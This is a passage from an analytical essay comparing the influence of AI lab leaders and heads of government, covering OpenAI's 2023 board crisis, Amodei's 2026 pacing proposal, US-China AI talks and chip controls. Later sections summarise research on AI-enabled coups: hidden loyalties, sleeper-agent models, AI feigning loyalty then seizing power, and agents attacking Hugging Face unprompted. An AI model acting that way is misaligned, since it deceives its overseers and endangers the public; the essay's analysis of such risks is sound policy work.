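The leaders who dropped the pledge were largely the same people who had made it, and there is no sign that their final values had changed. But their competitors had become stronger, and the leaders had more to lose by pausing alone. This is fairly good evidence that circumstances shape what leaders do. One could object that a promise tests character only once it becomes hard to keep, and that leaders more willing to give up power would have kept this one. Perhaps, but they would also have had to persuade their colleagues, staff and investors.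 Anthropic still paused some of its riskier training that summer.

OpenAI's change from a nonprofit to a company with outside investors supports the same conclusion. Training frontier models costs far more than donors were likely to give, and Microsoft has put more than $13 billion into OpenAI since 2019. Musk says that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, betrayed the founding mission. OpenAI says that Musk had supported a for-profit company himself. It also claims that he demanded 51% of the shares and the job of chief executive, according to Financial Express' *‘My concern with Sam was…’*.

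If OpenAI's account is right, Musk and Altman would both have turned the company toward profit, and they were fighting mainly over who would be in charge. A jury rejected Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The verdict doesn't show whether another leader would have kept OpenAI a nonprofit, but a leader who did so would have had to find the money elsewhere or let OpenAI fall behind.

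So leaders' character seems to affect how a lab's founders divide power and what limits the lab sets on how customers use its models. It has had much less visible effect on whether a lab keeps up with its rivals.

### Who could remove Altman?

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The directors had the legal power to do this without anyone else's permission. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the directors, later testified that he had spent months gathering evidence about Altman.

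The board lost within days. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, publicly offered jobs to Altman and anyone who left with him. Hundreds of employees signed a letter demanding Altman's return, according to Eastern Eye's *Mira Murati claims Sam Altman fostered rivalry among OpenAI executives*. Sutskever signed it too. The employees had a financial motive as well as loyalty, since the crisis endangered a planned sale of their shares.

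Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, ran the company for the first days after Altman's dismissal. Her testimony in the 2026 trial supports part of each side's case. She said Altman told one person one thing and the next person the opposite, and was at times deceptive (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026). In her most serious example, Altman told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that when a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no".

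Yet Murati wanted Altman to stay as chief executive. She thought the board's process was untrustworthy and feared that OpenAI would fall apart. She said her complaint was about his management.

When Musk's lawyer confronted Altman with former colleagues' accusations of dishonesty, Altman mostly asked to see the specific testimony or said he wasn't aware of it. OpenAI had earlier hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's dismissal. In March 2024 the firm found that trust between Altman and the board had broken down, but that his conduct didn't require his removal. It also found that concerns about product safety had not caused the dismissal.

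Many of the witnesses had something at stake. Murati now runs a rival company. Shivon Zilis, a former director who recalled the board's "extreme concern" at not having heard about the release of ChatGPT, works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him. Brockman, who testified that he once expected an angry Musk to hit him, is Altman's closest ally. The judge said the case would come down to whom the jurors believed, according to Mint's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Come Under Fire at OpenAI Trial*.

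The crisis is also rare evidence of who else might have led OpenAI. After two days, the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video service Twitch. Two months earlier, Shear had written that if AI was progressing at a speed of 10, he would prefer a speed of 1 or 2. So the plausible leaders differed a great deal in their stated views. But Shear lasted only about three days, and employees who were ready to leave for Microsoft were very unlikely to accept such a slowdown. A board can put an unusually cautious leader in charge only if the staff and investors will accept one.

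### Can researchers restrain their bosses?

*Researchers United?*, a Brookings essay by a venture capitalist, argues that people who care about the future of AI should pay less attention to chief executives and more to the researchers who build it. Very few people can extend what a frontier model does. One expert told the essay's author that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model, though the number has since grown. Some of these researchers earn $5 million or more a year. Losing them could destroy a lab, so they can demand changes much faster than a legislature can pass them.

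The same essay says this power is limited. Leaders control the budget, and a single employee probably can't stop a release. Employees who resign are replaced, often by people with similar ideas. The essay dates from early 2025, before AI systems could take over much of the researchers' work.

In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,171 employees from across the AI industry asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI development. They warned that AI might soon improve faster than anyone could understand or control, and that every company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

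Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, so this was not a revolt by staff against their leaders. The signatories didn't threaten to stop work or ask their own employers to pause. If so many senior people feel unable to slow their labs, competition probably constrains whoever is in charge. But they may also have asked for too little. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Murati's company, Thinking Machines, added that he would like labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved.

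Nobody has yet tried to slow a lab by threatening a mass departure, the threat that worked in 2023. That would be harder to organize, because the employees who fought for Altman were defending their company and the value of their shares, whereas a strike for slower progress would give the lab's rivals an advantage unless their staff went on strike too.

### Amodei's essay and his rivals' replies

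On 12 September 2026, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without being asked to. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet.

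Amodei doesn't want to halt training. He wants labs to take enough time to make their models safe, and thinks that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

- Each frontier lab gives independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have.
- Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where competition law stands in the way.
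- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* explains that Amodei also wants continued limits on chip exports to China, so that a slowdown doesn't let Beijing overtake the US.

Amodei had sounded very different eight months earlier. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, read Amodei's January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, as reaffirming his commitment to racing because others would go ahead regardless. The change could show openness to correction, since both of his reasons in September were new, or it could reflect his company's interests. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes that Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to his commercial ambitions. Karpf argues that Anthropic was winning the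 race by September and that all three steps would benefit it. He adds that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay going public.

Most of the other leaders quickly agreed with Amodei, according to The Indian Express's *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Altman promised to admit independent evaluators too, and said the next day that labs needn't wait for a new law or an exemption from competition law. Musk wrote "Dario is right" but made no promises. He had a business reason to be friendly, because Anthropic is a major customer for his data centres. Hassabis approved of the direction and promoted his own proposal for a standards body. Nadella agreed, but didn't want a handful of companies to control AI.

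Others suspected self-interest. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said labs that didn't want superintelligence could simply agree not to build it. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, compared the plan to a cartel.

The leaders' agreement is weak evidence about their character. Any lab gains if its rivals slow down, whether or not it slows down too, so a leader who secretly meant to race would also endorse the essay. Amodei's first step is better evidence because it would make cheating harder to hide. Anthropic also acted on it within five weeks. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that by 15 October, six people from METR had office space, company computers and access to internal systems. They could publish without Anthropic's approval, apart from limited redactions. Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators*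 (2026) that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they evaluate.

Karpf doubts that this will work. He notes that banks accept supervisors in their offices because governments require them to, whereas Anthropic invited its evaluators. If the evaluators earn a fraction of what Anthropic's employees do, he argues, they will eventually apply for jobs at the company. He compares the arrangement to Enron's relationship with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose Enron's fraud.

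METR's November report supports both sides. It criticized Anthropic's risk report, which a captured evaluator would be unlikely to do. But Anthropic had a much broader right to redact METR's report than the one announced in October. METR could at least tell readers that Anthropic had used this right and whether the findings depended on the missing material.

A leader whose lab is ahead has the least to lose from a general slowdown. If Anthropic fell behind and still slowed down, that would be stronger evidence about Amodei's character. The policy Anthropic adopted in February suggests that it would not slow down in that position.

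## How much depends on who heads the government?

A lab leader acting alone can carry out only the first of the three steps in Amodei's September plan, because the other two depend on rival labs and on governments. The office of head of government therefore matters a great deal, but it may not matter who holds it.

### What no lab can do for itself

Governments have several powers that no lab leader can replace.

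- They can bind every lab in the country at once. If one of five equal labs slows down alone, it loses customers to the other four. If a law slows all five, none of them loses ground to another, so even a leader who would never slow down alone might accept it.
- They can control exports. Anthropic can turn away Chinese customers, but it can't stop Nvidia from selling China the chips to train a rival model.
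- They can make agreements with other states and check that both sides keep them. Anthropic could invite METR into its own offices, but it can't get anyone into those of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese lab. A government can bargain for inspections, and it also has satellites and spies.
- They can threaten force. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that a state would sabotage a rival's AI project if that project was about to give the rival dominance. It would begin with cyberattacks and might end by bombing data centres. Meta, where Wang now works, can't make such threats itself.

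Lab leaders have asked governments to use some of these powers. Altman told US senators in May 2023 that a new agency should license the most powerful models, and Amodei signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked for government help in controlling the pace of AI. A leader who could slow the whole industry wouldn't need to ask, so these requests are good evidence that the leaders' power is limited. They are weaker evidence of what the leaders want, because a leader risks little by asking for a law that Congress is unlikely to pass.

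### From Biden's order to Trump's revocation

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. It covered any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, more than any publicly known model had used. The company had to tell the Commerce Department what it was training, how it protected the model's weights from theft, and how the model had done in tests for dangerous abilities. The order gave officials no power to stop the training or the release. The department proposed a permanent system of regular reports but hadn't finished it when Biden left office.

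Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. Kamala Harris, Biden's vice president and the losing candidate, had promoted the administration's AI policy abroad and would almost certainly have kept the order. Another Republican might well have revoked it, since many Republicans and their donors in the technology industry disliked it. The party's 2024 platform also promised to revoke it, but Trump's campaign largely wrote that platform, so it isn't independent evidence of what another Republican would have done. The revocation probably depended more on which party won than on Trump himself.

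It also had a limited effect. The Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, which Biden had set up, was renamed but kept testing models with the labs' consent. The government did lose the right to demand information about models still in training. That may have mattered in 2026, because a president with a working reporting system could have learned sooner about the acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic.

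Chip exports are a better candidate for a policy that depended on Trump personally. In 2022 Biden barred China from buying the most advanced AI chips, and Trump kept most of those restrictions. But in December 2025 he agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a powerful chip that Biden's rules had blocked, in return for a quarter of the revenue.

Trump's Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, favoured selling American chips to China, while his Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took a harder line, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). If officials who serve the same president and see much the same intelligence disagree this strongly, other people who could plausibly have been president would probably have disagreed too. In November 2026 Trump said he wanted China to get only "older chips" and would accept selling it no chips at all, though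 he warned that it would then make its own.

### Did Trump change, or did AI?

Until late 2026 Trump opposed almost any limit on AI, which he prefers to call "super intelligence". In September he wrote that the only guardrail it needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to Axios. Before Chinese leader Xi Jinping visited Washington that month, Trump wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. After the visit he said the US was "not going to be putting on brakes".

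EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global rules for AI at a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, he told reporters, "Problem is, it may be too super," and announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". The two positions are compatible if he objects to rules that many countries write together but not to a deal he makes himself.

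Comparing Trump's policies at different times is useful because the person stays the same, so a change in policy must come from something else. Many events could have caused the change. In June officials came to see Anthropic's Fable 5 as a security risk, and in July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. KJZZ adds that growing technology outages in the US had led Trump to replace the White House's cyber director, and that voters from both parties had shown in the midterm elections that they opposed unlimited construction of data centres.

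Any president would have faced these events. Harris would probably also have restricted a model her officials thought dangerous, and she would have had to negotiate with the labs, as Trump did over the June order and the White House Accord. She might have improvised less, because she would have had the reporting system.

However, this shows only that circumstances can move Trump, not that they would have moved another president at the same time. In the timing model, a few months' delay can be decisive. A president who took AI risk seriously in early 2025 might have had inspectors in the labs by the time METR arrived at Anthropic.

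The next presidential term begins in January 2029. If the decisive choices come in 2027 or 2028, the 2024 election has already settled who will make them for the United States, unless Trump leaves office early and Vice President JD Vance succeeds him. People who expect slower AI progress have much more reason to care who wins in 2028.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed

Diplomacy with China is the strongest evidence that heads of government matter, because no lab leader can conduct it in their place. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November, and they plan to meet again in Miami in December.

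The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet on the September results. Beijing gave its version in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026) and in a later statement described in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The fullest American account of the November results is Bessent's, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account in the table is from Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

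| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, September | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November; a channel for communicating about incidents; a shared decision to use the term "super intelligence" | More dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI; joint prevention of misuse; a channel for communicating about incidents; AI under human control |
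| Shenzhen, November | "Joint guardrails", according to Trump; humans involved in any military decision that AI makes, according to Bessent | Xi's call for more coordination against safety risks and for AI that always remains under human control |

The two governments agree most clearly about the incident channel. Suppose a swarm of American AI agents broke into a Chinese electricity company without being asked to. Chinese officials might have only hours to decide whether the US had attacked them. Through a working channel, Washington could explain that the break-in was an accident, though this would help only if Washington knew that it was and Beijing believed the explanation. But according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the White House gave no date for opening the channel, and it is unclear which incidents would justify using it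 or what information each side would share.

The November results are harder to judge. Bessent said both leaders agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, and that competition between the two countries would not affect this. Xinhua's account contains neither that promise nor the joint guardrails. Xi may have agreed to more in private than Beijing published, or the Americans may have turned his general remarks about human control into a specific commitment.

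Even if the promise is as Bessent described it, neither side could easily check that the other was keeping it. An officer who approves an AI's recommendation after two seconds still counts as "involved", and nobody outside the command centre can tell whether the officer thought about it. Limits on training would be easier to verify, since large data centres are visible from space and need a lot of electricity, but neither government has announced such limits.

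Biden had made a similar agreement before Trump. American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two presidents with very different views on AI got similar promises from Xi, which suggests that both countries have a lasting interest in keeping control of their weapons and that most plausible presidents would have reached some agreement of this kind.

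### Friendship and chip controls

Both governments still describe the two leaders' relationship as essential. In July, a Chinese spokesperson called diplomacy between heads of state "irreplaceable", according to Global Times' *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders’ AI consensus* (2026). NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Leaders have an obvious reason to talk this way, but some analysts agree. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told NDTV that Trump was "Xi's best option" because divisions within his administration were driving the latest export controls.

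Trump's wish for a friendly summit with Xi limited US chip controls but did not stop them. According to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, he had put off tougher limits, saying "I do not think you want to insult China just before you get there". But on 16 November, the Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. The change followed a spying scandal that had led Jensen Huang to resign as Nvidia's chief executive, and it took effect the day Trump met Xi.

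Zhu Feng of Nanjing University told NDTV that the summit wouldn't change America's basic choice to compete with China. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports that another Chinese scholar, Cui Fan, thinks the US wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. That description would also fit Biden, whose national security adviser said in 2022 that the US needed "as large of a lead as possible" in some technologies. Trump seems to differ mainly in holding more frequent and warmer meetings and in being more willing to sell chips.

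The meetings could still become important if they lead to limits that both sides can verify, but the pace so far is discouraging. Kuo Yu-jen, a political scientist in Taiwan, says Xi's goal has been to "keep dragging things out and keep talking", according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat, says Beijing has learned to keep its promises step by step. That approach may be sensible for trading soybeans for tariff cuts, but if the decision window for AI lasts only a year, a treaty negotiated at this pace would come too late.

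### How Beijing steers its labs

China's leading AI labs are mostly private companies, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, but Xi's government influences them in several ways.

The Chinese government's most direct control over AI companies is a filing system. Since August 2023, companies that offer the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of shaping public opinion have had to complete a security assessment and file with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. They must show, among other things, that the model avoids forbidden political content. The rules exempt models that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public, so they govern releases much more than research inside the lab, as the American restrictions of June 2026 do.

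China's leaders use national plans to show companies and local officials what they want. A 2017 plan set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Nobody has to follow such a plan in detail, but state banks, local governments and state-owned companies use it to guide what they finance and buy. A lab that works on the government's priorities can expect customers and cheap credit.

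The government also influences which computers the labs use. It subsidizes data centres and has discouraged companies from buying some Nvidia chips so that they buy Chinese ones instead. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips because they were trying to build up their own chip industry, which he thought was "probably many years behind".

The Chinese government has good reasons not to seize the country's AI labs. Several private companies trying different ideas may find the best one sooner than a ministry would. Private companies also attract researchers who might avoid a government job and foreign customers who would distrust a state-owned model. If one fails, investors bear most of the loss.

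The Communist Party can also make companies obey without owning them. In November 2020, regulators stopped the stock market listing of the payments company Ant Group two days before trading was due to begin. Its founder, Jack Ma, had criticized them in a speech less than two weeks earlier. He then disappeared from public view for almost three months. A Chinese lab leader who knows what happened to Ma is much less likely than Amodei to sue the government.

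### Does Xi matter more than an American president?

Jones and Olken found that leaders had a clear effect on growth only among autocrats, so one might expect Xi to have the larger personal influence on AI. He leads the party, the state and the armed forces, and has faced no presidential term limit since 2018. No court, legislature or opposition newspaper can stop him, so his leverage in the variance formula is very large.

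Plausible leaders may differ less from one another in China than in the United States, which would make it matter less who leads China. Xi spent about 25 years in local and provincial posts before joining the national leadership, and Mukunda would expect such a long selection to produce similar candidates. Trump had never held public office before becoming president. Suppose a Chinese leader has twice the leverage of an American president over how his country handles AI, but plausible Chinese leaders differ only a third as much as plausible American ones. The Chinese leader's contribution to the variance would then be (2 × ⅓)², or about 44%, of the American's. If the spread were the same in both countries, the Chinese leader's contribution would be four times the American's.

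China's selection process may not make leaders so alike. When Xi took power in 2012, many observers wrongly expected him to be a cautious reformer who would govern by consensus. Candidates who have to please their superiors for decades may learn to hide their differences until they reach the top.

Xi's public statements on AI are weak evidence of how much depends on him personally. He has said repeatedly that humans must stay in control of it, and he sounded more cautious than Trump through most of 2026. But a Chinese leader's official remarks usually express a position the party has prepared, so another leader might have used nearly the same words.

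Concentrated power can also shorten the time a state takes to make and enforce a decision, but it may lengthen the time it takes to notice a problem. Xi can decide quickly and enforce his decision almost at once. In December 2022 his government abandoned most of its strict Covid controls within weeks, after keeping them for nearly three years. But officials who fear punishment hesitate to report bad news. At the start of the pandemic, local authorities in Wuhan reprimanded doctors who had warned colleagues about the new disease. An engineer who discovered that a Chinese model was deceiving its makers might hesitate to report it for the same reason.

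### If a Chinese lab led

American labs are probably still ahead. Trump told CBS News and other reporters in September that the US led by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", although he has an interest in claiming a large lead.

If a Chinese lab overtook the American labs, its leader would probably have less freedom than Altman or Amodei has now. In the timing model, with a 12-month window, the lab leader's share would be less than 1% if Beijing needed one month to notice a decisive advance and take command, compared with 90% for a nine-month delay.

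One month may be too optimistic, because China's filing rules exempt internal research. Several Chinese labs also publish their models' weights, which anyone can then download and modify. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has chosen to do this, and the government has allowed it. Even under Xi, a lab's founder could therefore make an irreversible choice by publishing a dangerous model before officials understood it. Officials could punish the founder, but they couldn't recall the copies.

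A Chinese lead would also give the American president more to decide. The president might take command of the American labs, try to sabotage the Chinese one, or offer Beijing an agreement. Plausible presidents could easily choose differently, and an American lab leader would have little say. The claim that lab leaders matter more than heads of government is therefore much more convincing if the leading lab is American.

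## Who is likelier to abuse control of advanced AI, a lab leader or a head of government?

A president who took control of the American labs to counter a Chinese lead might not give them back. Such a president, or a lab leader with a model far ahead of everyone else's, could use AI to seize power illegally or hold on to it. Until now, anyone who tried this has needed the help of many other people.

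### Why rulers have needed other people

Even a dictator needs other people to patrol the streets, collect taxes and run the power stations, and those people can stop working or turn on the ruler. The political scientist Milan Svolik found that insiders overthrew, in coups, about two thirds of the dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008.

Refusals can stop an elected leader too. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Enough lawmakers got inside to vote down the decree within about three hours. The commander of the special forces later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag lawmakers out, and that he hadn't obeyed. Yoon denied giving the order. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office four months later.

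In the AXRP podcast interview *46 - Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Forethought researcher Tom Davidson explains that soldiers tend to join the side they expect to win. A small part of an army can therefore carry out a coup if the rest does nothing. But the new rulers still need a working country. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that eventually handed back power because so much of society was dissatisfied with it.

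Sufficiently advanced AI could replace the people who might refuse a leader's illegal order. Suppose the order needs ten officials to carry it out, and each has an 80% chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten obey is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If AI systems that always obey replace all ten, the chance is 100%. A lawful leader would never give the order, so the difference between a lawful and an unlawful leader in the chance that it is carried out grows from about 11 percentage points to 100. In reality, one official's refusal encourages others to refuse, but AI would still make the leader's character matter much more.

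A leader's past behaviour may be a poor guide to what they would do with control of advanced AI. Some leaders might consider seizing power only if they saw a clear opportunity, and no president or chief executive has yet had the opportunity that such control would give them. Dark traits would add to the danger, but a leader without them might still seize power out of a sincere belief that their rivals are worse.

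### Workforces that obey one person

Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways AI could make coups easier in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). AI workforces could be loyal to a single leader, AI systems could have hidden loyalties, and a few people could have exclusive access to the most powerful systems. All three require AI far more capable than existed at the time, including robots that could replace soldiers.

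The danger of a loyal workforce is greatest in the armed forces. Forethought imagines a country that rushes to buy military robots because a rival is threatening it. The makers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which takes priority if the two conflict, so in some situations the robots would obey an illegal order.

A head of government has a clear advantage over a lab leader in commanding military force. As commander in chief, an American president already has the right to give the armed forces orders, and Davidson thinks current law might allow military robots that simply follow those orders. Such robots would lack the strong loyalty to the Constitution that American soldiers have today and expect of their colleagues. A lab leader commands only a company, and replacing its engineers with obedient AI would remove people who might object but wouldn't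 give the leader any troops.

Forethought doesn't expect AI to be slavishly loyal by default. Military systems will attract a lot of scrutiny, and there will be pressure to make them follow the law. The president also needs a lab to supply the systems. A lab that refuses the president's terms, as Anthropic refused the Pentagon's over autonomous weapons, is a real obstacle, though a smaller one if another lab accepts them.

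### Hidden loyalties

An AI system with a hidden loyalty would behave normally while secretly serving one person or group. Forethought thinks lab leaders pose the greatest risk of this kind, because they control training. If AI systems had replaced most of a lab's staff, its chief executive could tell them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him or her, and each generation could pass the loyalty on. Customers, possibly including the armed forces, would then rely on systems that served the chief executive.

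Researchers have already built small-scale "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they have a chance to act on it. Forethought expects that outsiders would find a hidden loyalty very hard to detect if the lab's technology were far ahead of theirs.

A president could also try to have a hidden loyalty built into an AI system, but would need accomplices inside a lab, as would foreign spies.

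This plan seems difficult even for a lab leader, for two reasons. Labs still employ many researchers who might notice and talk. Labs also can't yet reliably check whether a model has learned the values they openly try to teach it, so a chief executive couldn't be sure it had learned a secret loyalty either. Forethought considers a case in which someone stages a coup with AI that only pretends to be loyal. If the coup succeeded, the AI might then take power for itself.

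### Exclusive access

Forethought estimates that by 2030 a lab could run between one and ten billion copies of an AI system, if each copy needed no more computation than a human brain. Whoever had sole use of them could put more work into weapons research, hacking and political strategy than the rest of the world combined.

A lab leader would have access to advanced AI first, perhaps during the most important months of a fast takeoff. Exclusive access would matter much less if rivals were only weeks behind, but Forethought thinks one project could gain a very large lead once AI does most AI research.

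A head of government could get exclusive access later by demanding it on security grounds. In the summer of 2026, the government controlled who could use GPT-5.6, which was a mild and temporary version of this. Davidson thinks such access would help most in an executive coup, in which an elected leader gradually removes the checks on their own power. This usually takes years of manoeuvring against courts, legislatures and opposition parties, and a president with much better AI than the opposition would have a large advantage.

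Power could also become concentrated without a coup. In a conversation with podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi, Hadshar described a future United States that still holds elections. Parties choose candidates with the help of biased AI systems from large technology companies, so they pick people those companies approve of. Few people have jobs, and voters choose whoever offers the best benefits. A small group then decides foreign policy and investment, and most people don't object because they are getting richer. In this scenario, company leaders gain more than politicians do, without needing an army.

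### What Davidson's estimates rest on

Forethought calls the risk of AI-enabled coups "significant" if nobody acts, but thinks countermeasures could make it very low. Davidson told AXRP that military coups are very rare in mature democracies and that executive coups are rare but possible. He thinks AI makes executive coups "a fair bit more plausible".

The judgments about ordinary coups rest on history, but nobody has yet staged an AI-enabled coup, so the judgment about AI rests on the argument that rulers will no longer need people. That judgment also assumes that AI will surpass the best human experts in the relevant fields. Someone who doubts that robots will replace soldiers within the next few decades has reason to consider the risk from heads of government much lower, but could still worry about hacking and propaganda.

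### If they work together

A lab leader and a head of government could each supply what the other lacks. The lab has the AI systems and the people who understand them, while the government has soldiers, legal authority and the ability to keep the project secret. An American president can also pardon federal crimes, including those of a lab's chief executive who helped.

An alliance between a lab leader and a head of government would be dangerous because each normally checks the other. A lab can refuse to build an obedient army, and a government can investigate a lab that seems to be hiding something, but neither would do so if they were partners.

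A ruler and a lab's chief executive would have good reasons to distrust each other, though. A ruler with a loyal AI workforce would no longer need allies, and might remove the chief executive first. The ruler could never be sure whom the AI workforce would ultimately obey. This distrust might prevent an alliance, or it might only make the partners act sooner.

A president who wants to seize power can find a willing lab more easily when there are several. Suppose a president and five lab leaders each have a 5% chance of being willing to help seize power, independently of one another. If the president needs one particular lab, the chance that both the president and its leader are willing is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. If any of the five labs is enough, the chance that at least one lab leader is willing is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The chance that the president and at least one lab leader are both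 willing is then 0.05 × 23%, or about 1.1%. The Pentagon found a second lab within hours of its break with Anthropic.

On the other hand, a president with only one willing lab would face opponents with access to four other labs' models. If those models were nearly as good, the president wouldn't have exclusive access to advanced AI.

The partnership needn't be voluntary. The Pentagon official Emil Michael has vowed to use export controls against labs that don't cooperate with the government, according to a headline in The Information. Ilya Sutskever seems to have worried about worse than export controls. Fortune (2025) reports that in 2023, when he was OpenAI's chief scientist, he told his team they would build a bunker before releasing AGI because governments everywhere would want the technology so badly.

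### Elections, courts and boards

The formal checks on an American president are much stronger than those on most lab leaders.

| | US president | Lab leader |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses them | Voters, through the Electoral College | Founders, directors or a controlling shareholder |
| Time in office | Four years, with at most two elected terms | No limit |
| Who can remove them | Voters, or Congress by impeachment | Directors at OpenAI and Anthropic; almost nobody but Musk himself at SpaceX |
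| Who can block a decision | Courts, Congress and officials who refuse | Governments, courts and staff who refuse |
| Personal liability | Broad immunity from prosecution for official acts | Ordinary criminal and civil law |
| Where checks have failed | Venezuela and Hungary, among heads of government | OpenAI in 2023 |

These checks can fail slowly. Venezuela had been a democracy for decades when Hugo Chávez won the presidency in 1998. He and his successor, Nicolás Maduro, filled the courts with loyalists, and a referendum abolished presidential term limits in 2009. By 2020 most observers considered the country authoritarian. Davidson also cites Hungary, which became more autocratic as its government removed checks one at a time, and says many commentators see the same process in the United States. Impeachment is a weak remedy there, since the House has impeached three presidents and the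 Senate has convicted none of them.

Checks inside companies can fail in days, as OpenAI's did when the board tried to dismiss Altman. Employees who warn outsiders also risk their jobs. 龙 reports in *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路* that OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety, saying they had improperly shared information with outside organizations. Some of their colleagues privately questioned the company's commitment to safety. OpenAI may have had good grounds, since labs have secrets to protect, but a rule against leaks also protects a chief executive who has something to hide.

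A government can still arrest a lab's chief executive, which is a powerful outside check. No domestic authority stands above a president in the same way. Presidents are restrained mainly by other parts of their own government, whose staff AI could replace.

A head of government seems more likely to abuse control of advanced AI if progress is slow enough for armies and ministries to adopt it before anyone has a decisive lead. A head of government already commands the armed forces, and elected leaders have dismantled democracies before. A lab leader is the more likely abuser in a fast takeoff, when one lab has a large secret lead and no longer needs most of its staff. This comparison applies to democracies. In China, Xi already has few formal checks left to remove, so AI would mainly make his rule, or a successor's, harder to end.

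### Amodei's ranking

In his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei worried most about those with the best access to AI, the most political power to start from, or a history of repression. He ranked the Chinese Communist Party first, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, other non-democratic countries with large data centres, and then AI companies.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Amodei's reasons for including companies like his own. They control large data centres, train the best models and know most about using them, and some have daily contact with enormous numbers of users. He wrote that they could use their products to "brainwash their massive consumer user base" and that their governance "deserves a lot of scrutiny".

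Few chief executives describe their own industry as a threat to democracy, so his warning deserves some credit. But ranking companies below governments also suits a company that wants to keep its independence. The ranking is reasonable by his own criteria, because a lab leader has excellent access to AI but little political power and no record of repression. It would be less reasonable if a lab had a long secret lead, since access would then matter much more than political power or a record of repression.

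An Effective Altruism Forum post, *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, objects to how Amodei treats autocracies. It argues that other countries should ask whether a state is aggressive, not whether it is autocratic, because a government can oppress its own people without threatening other countries. The objection is fair if the worry is about war, but weaker if advanced AI lets one country dominate all the others, because foreigners might then have to live under a government that had never attacked anyone before.

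Amodei doesn't trust democracies unconditionally either. He wants them to use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic rivals. The Decoder reports that his main concern about autonomous weapons is that there might be too few "fingers on the button".

By June, Amodei had moved from ranking the dangers to arguing for checks on everyone. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he doubted that AI could "safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies" and cited the East India Company as a warning.

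### Altman on one company taking control

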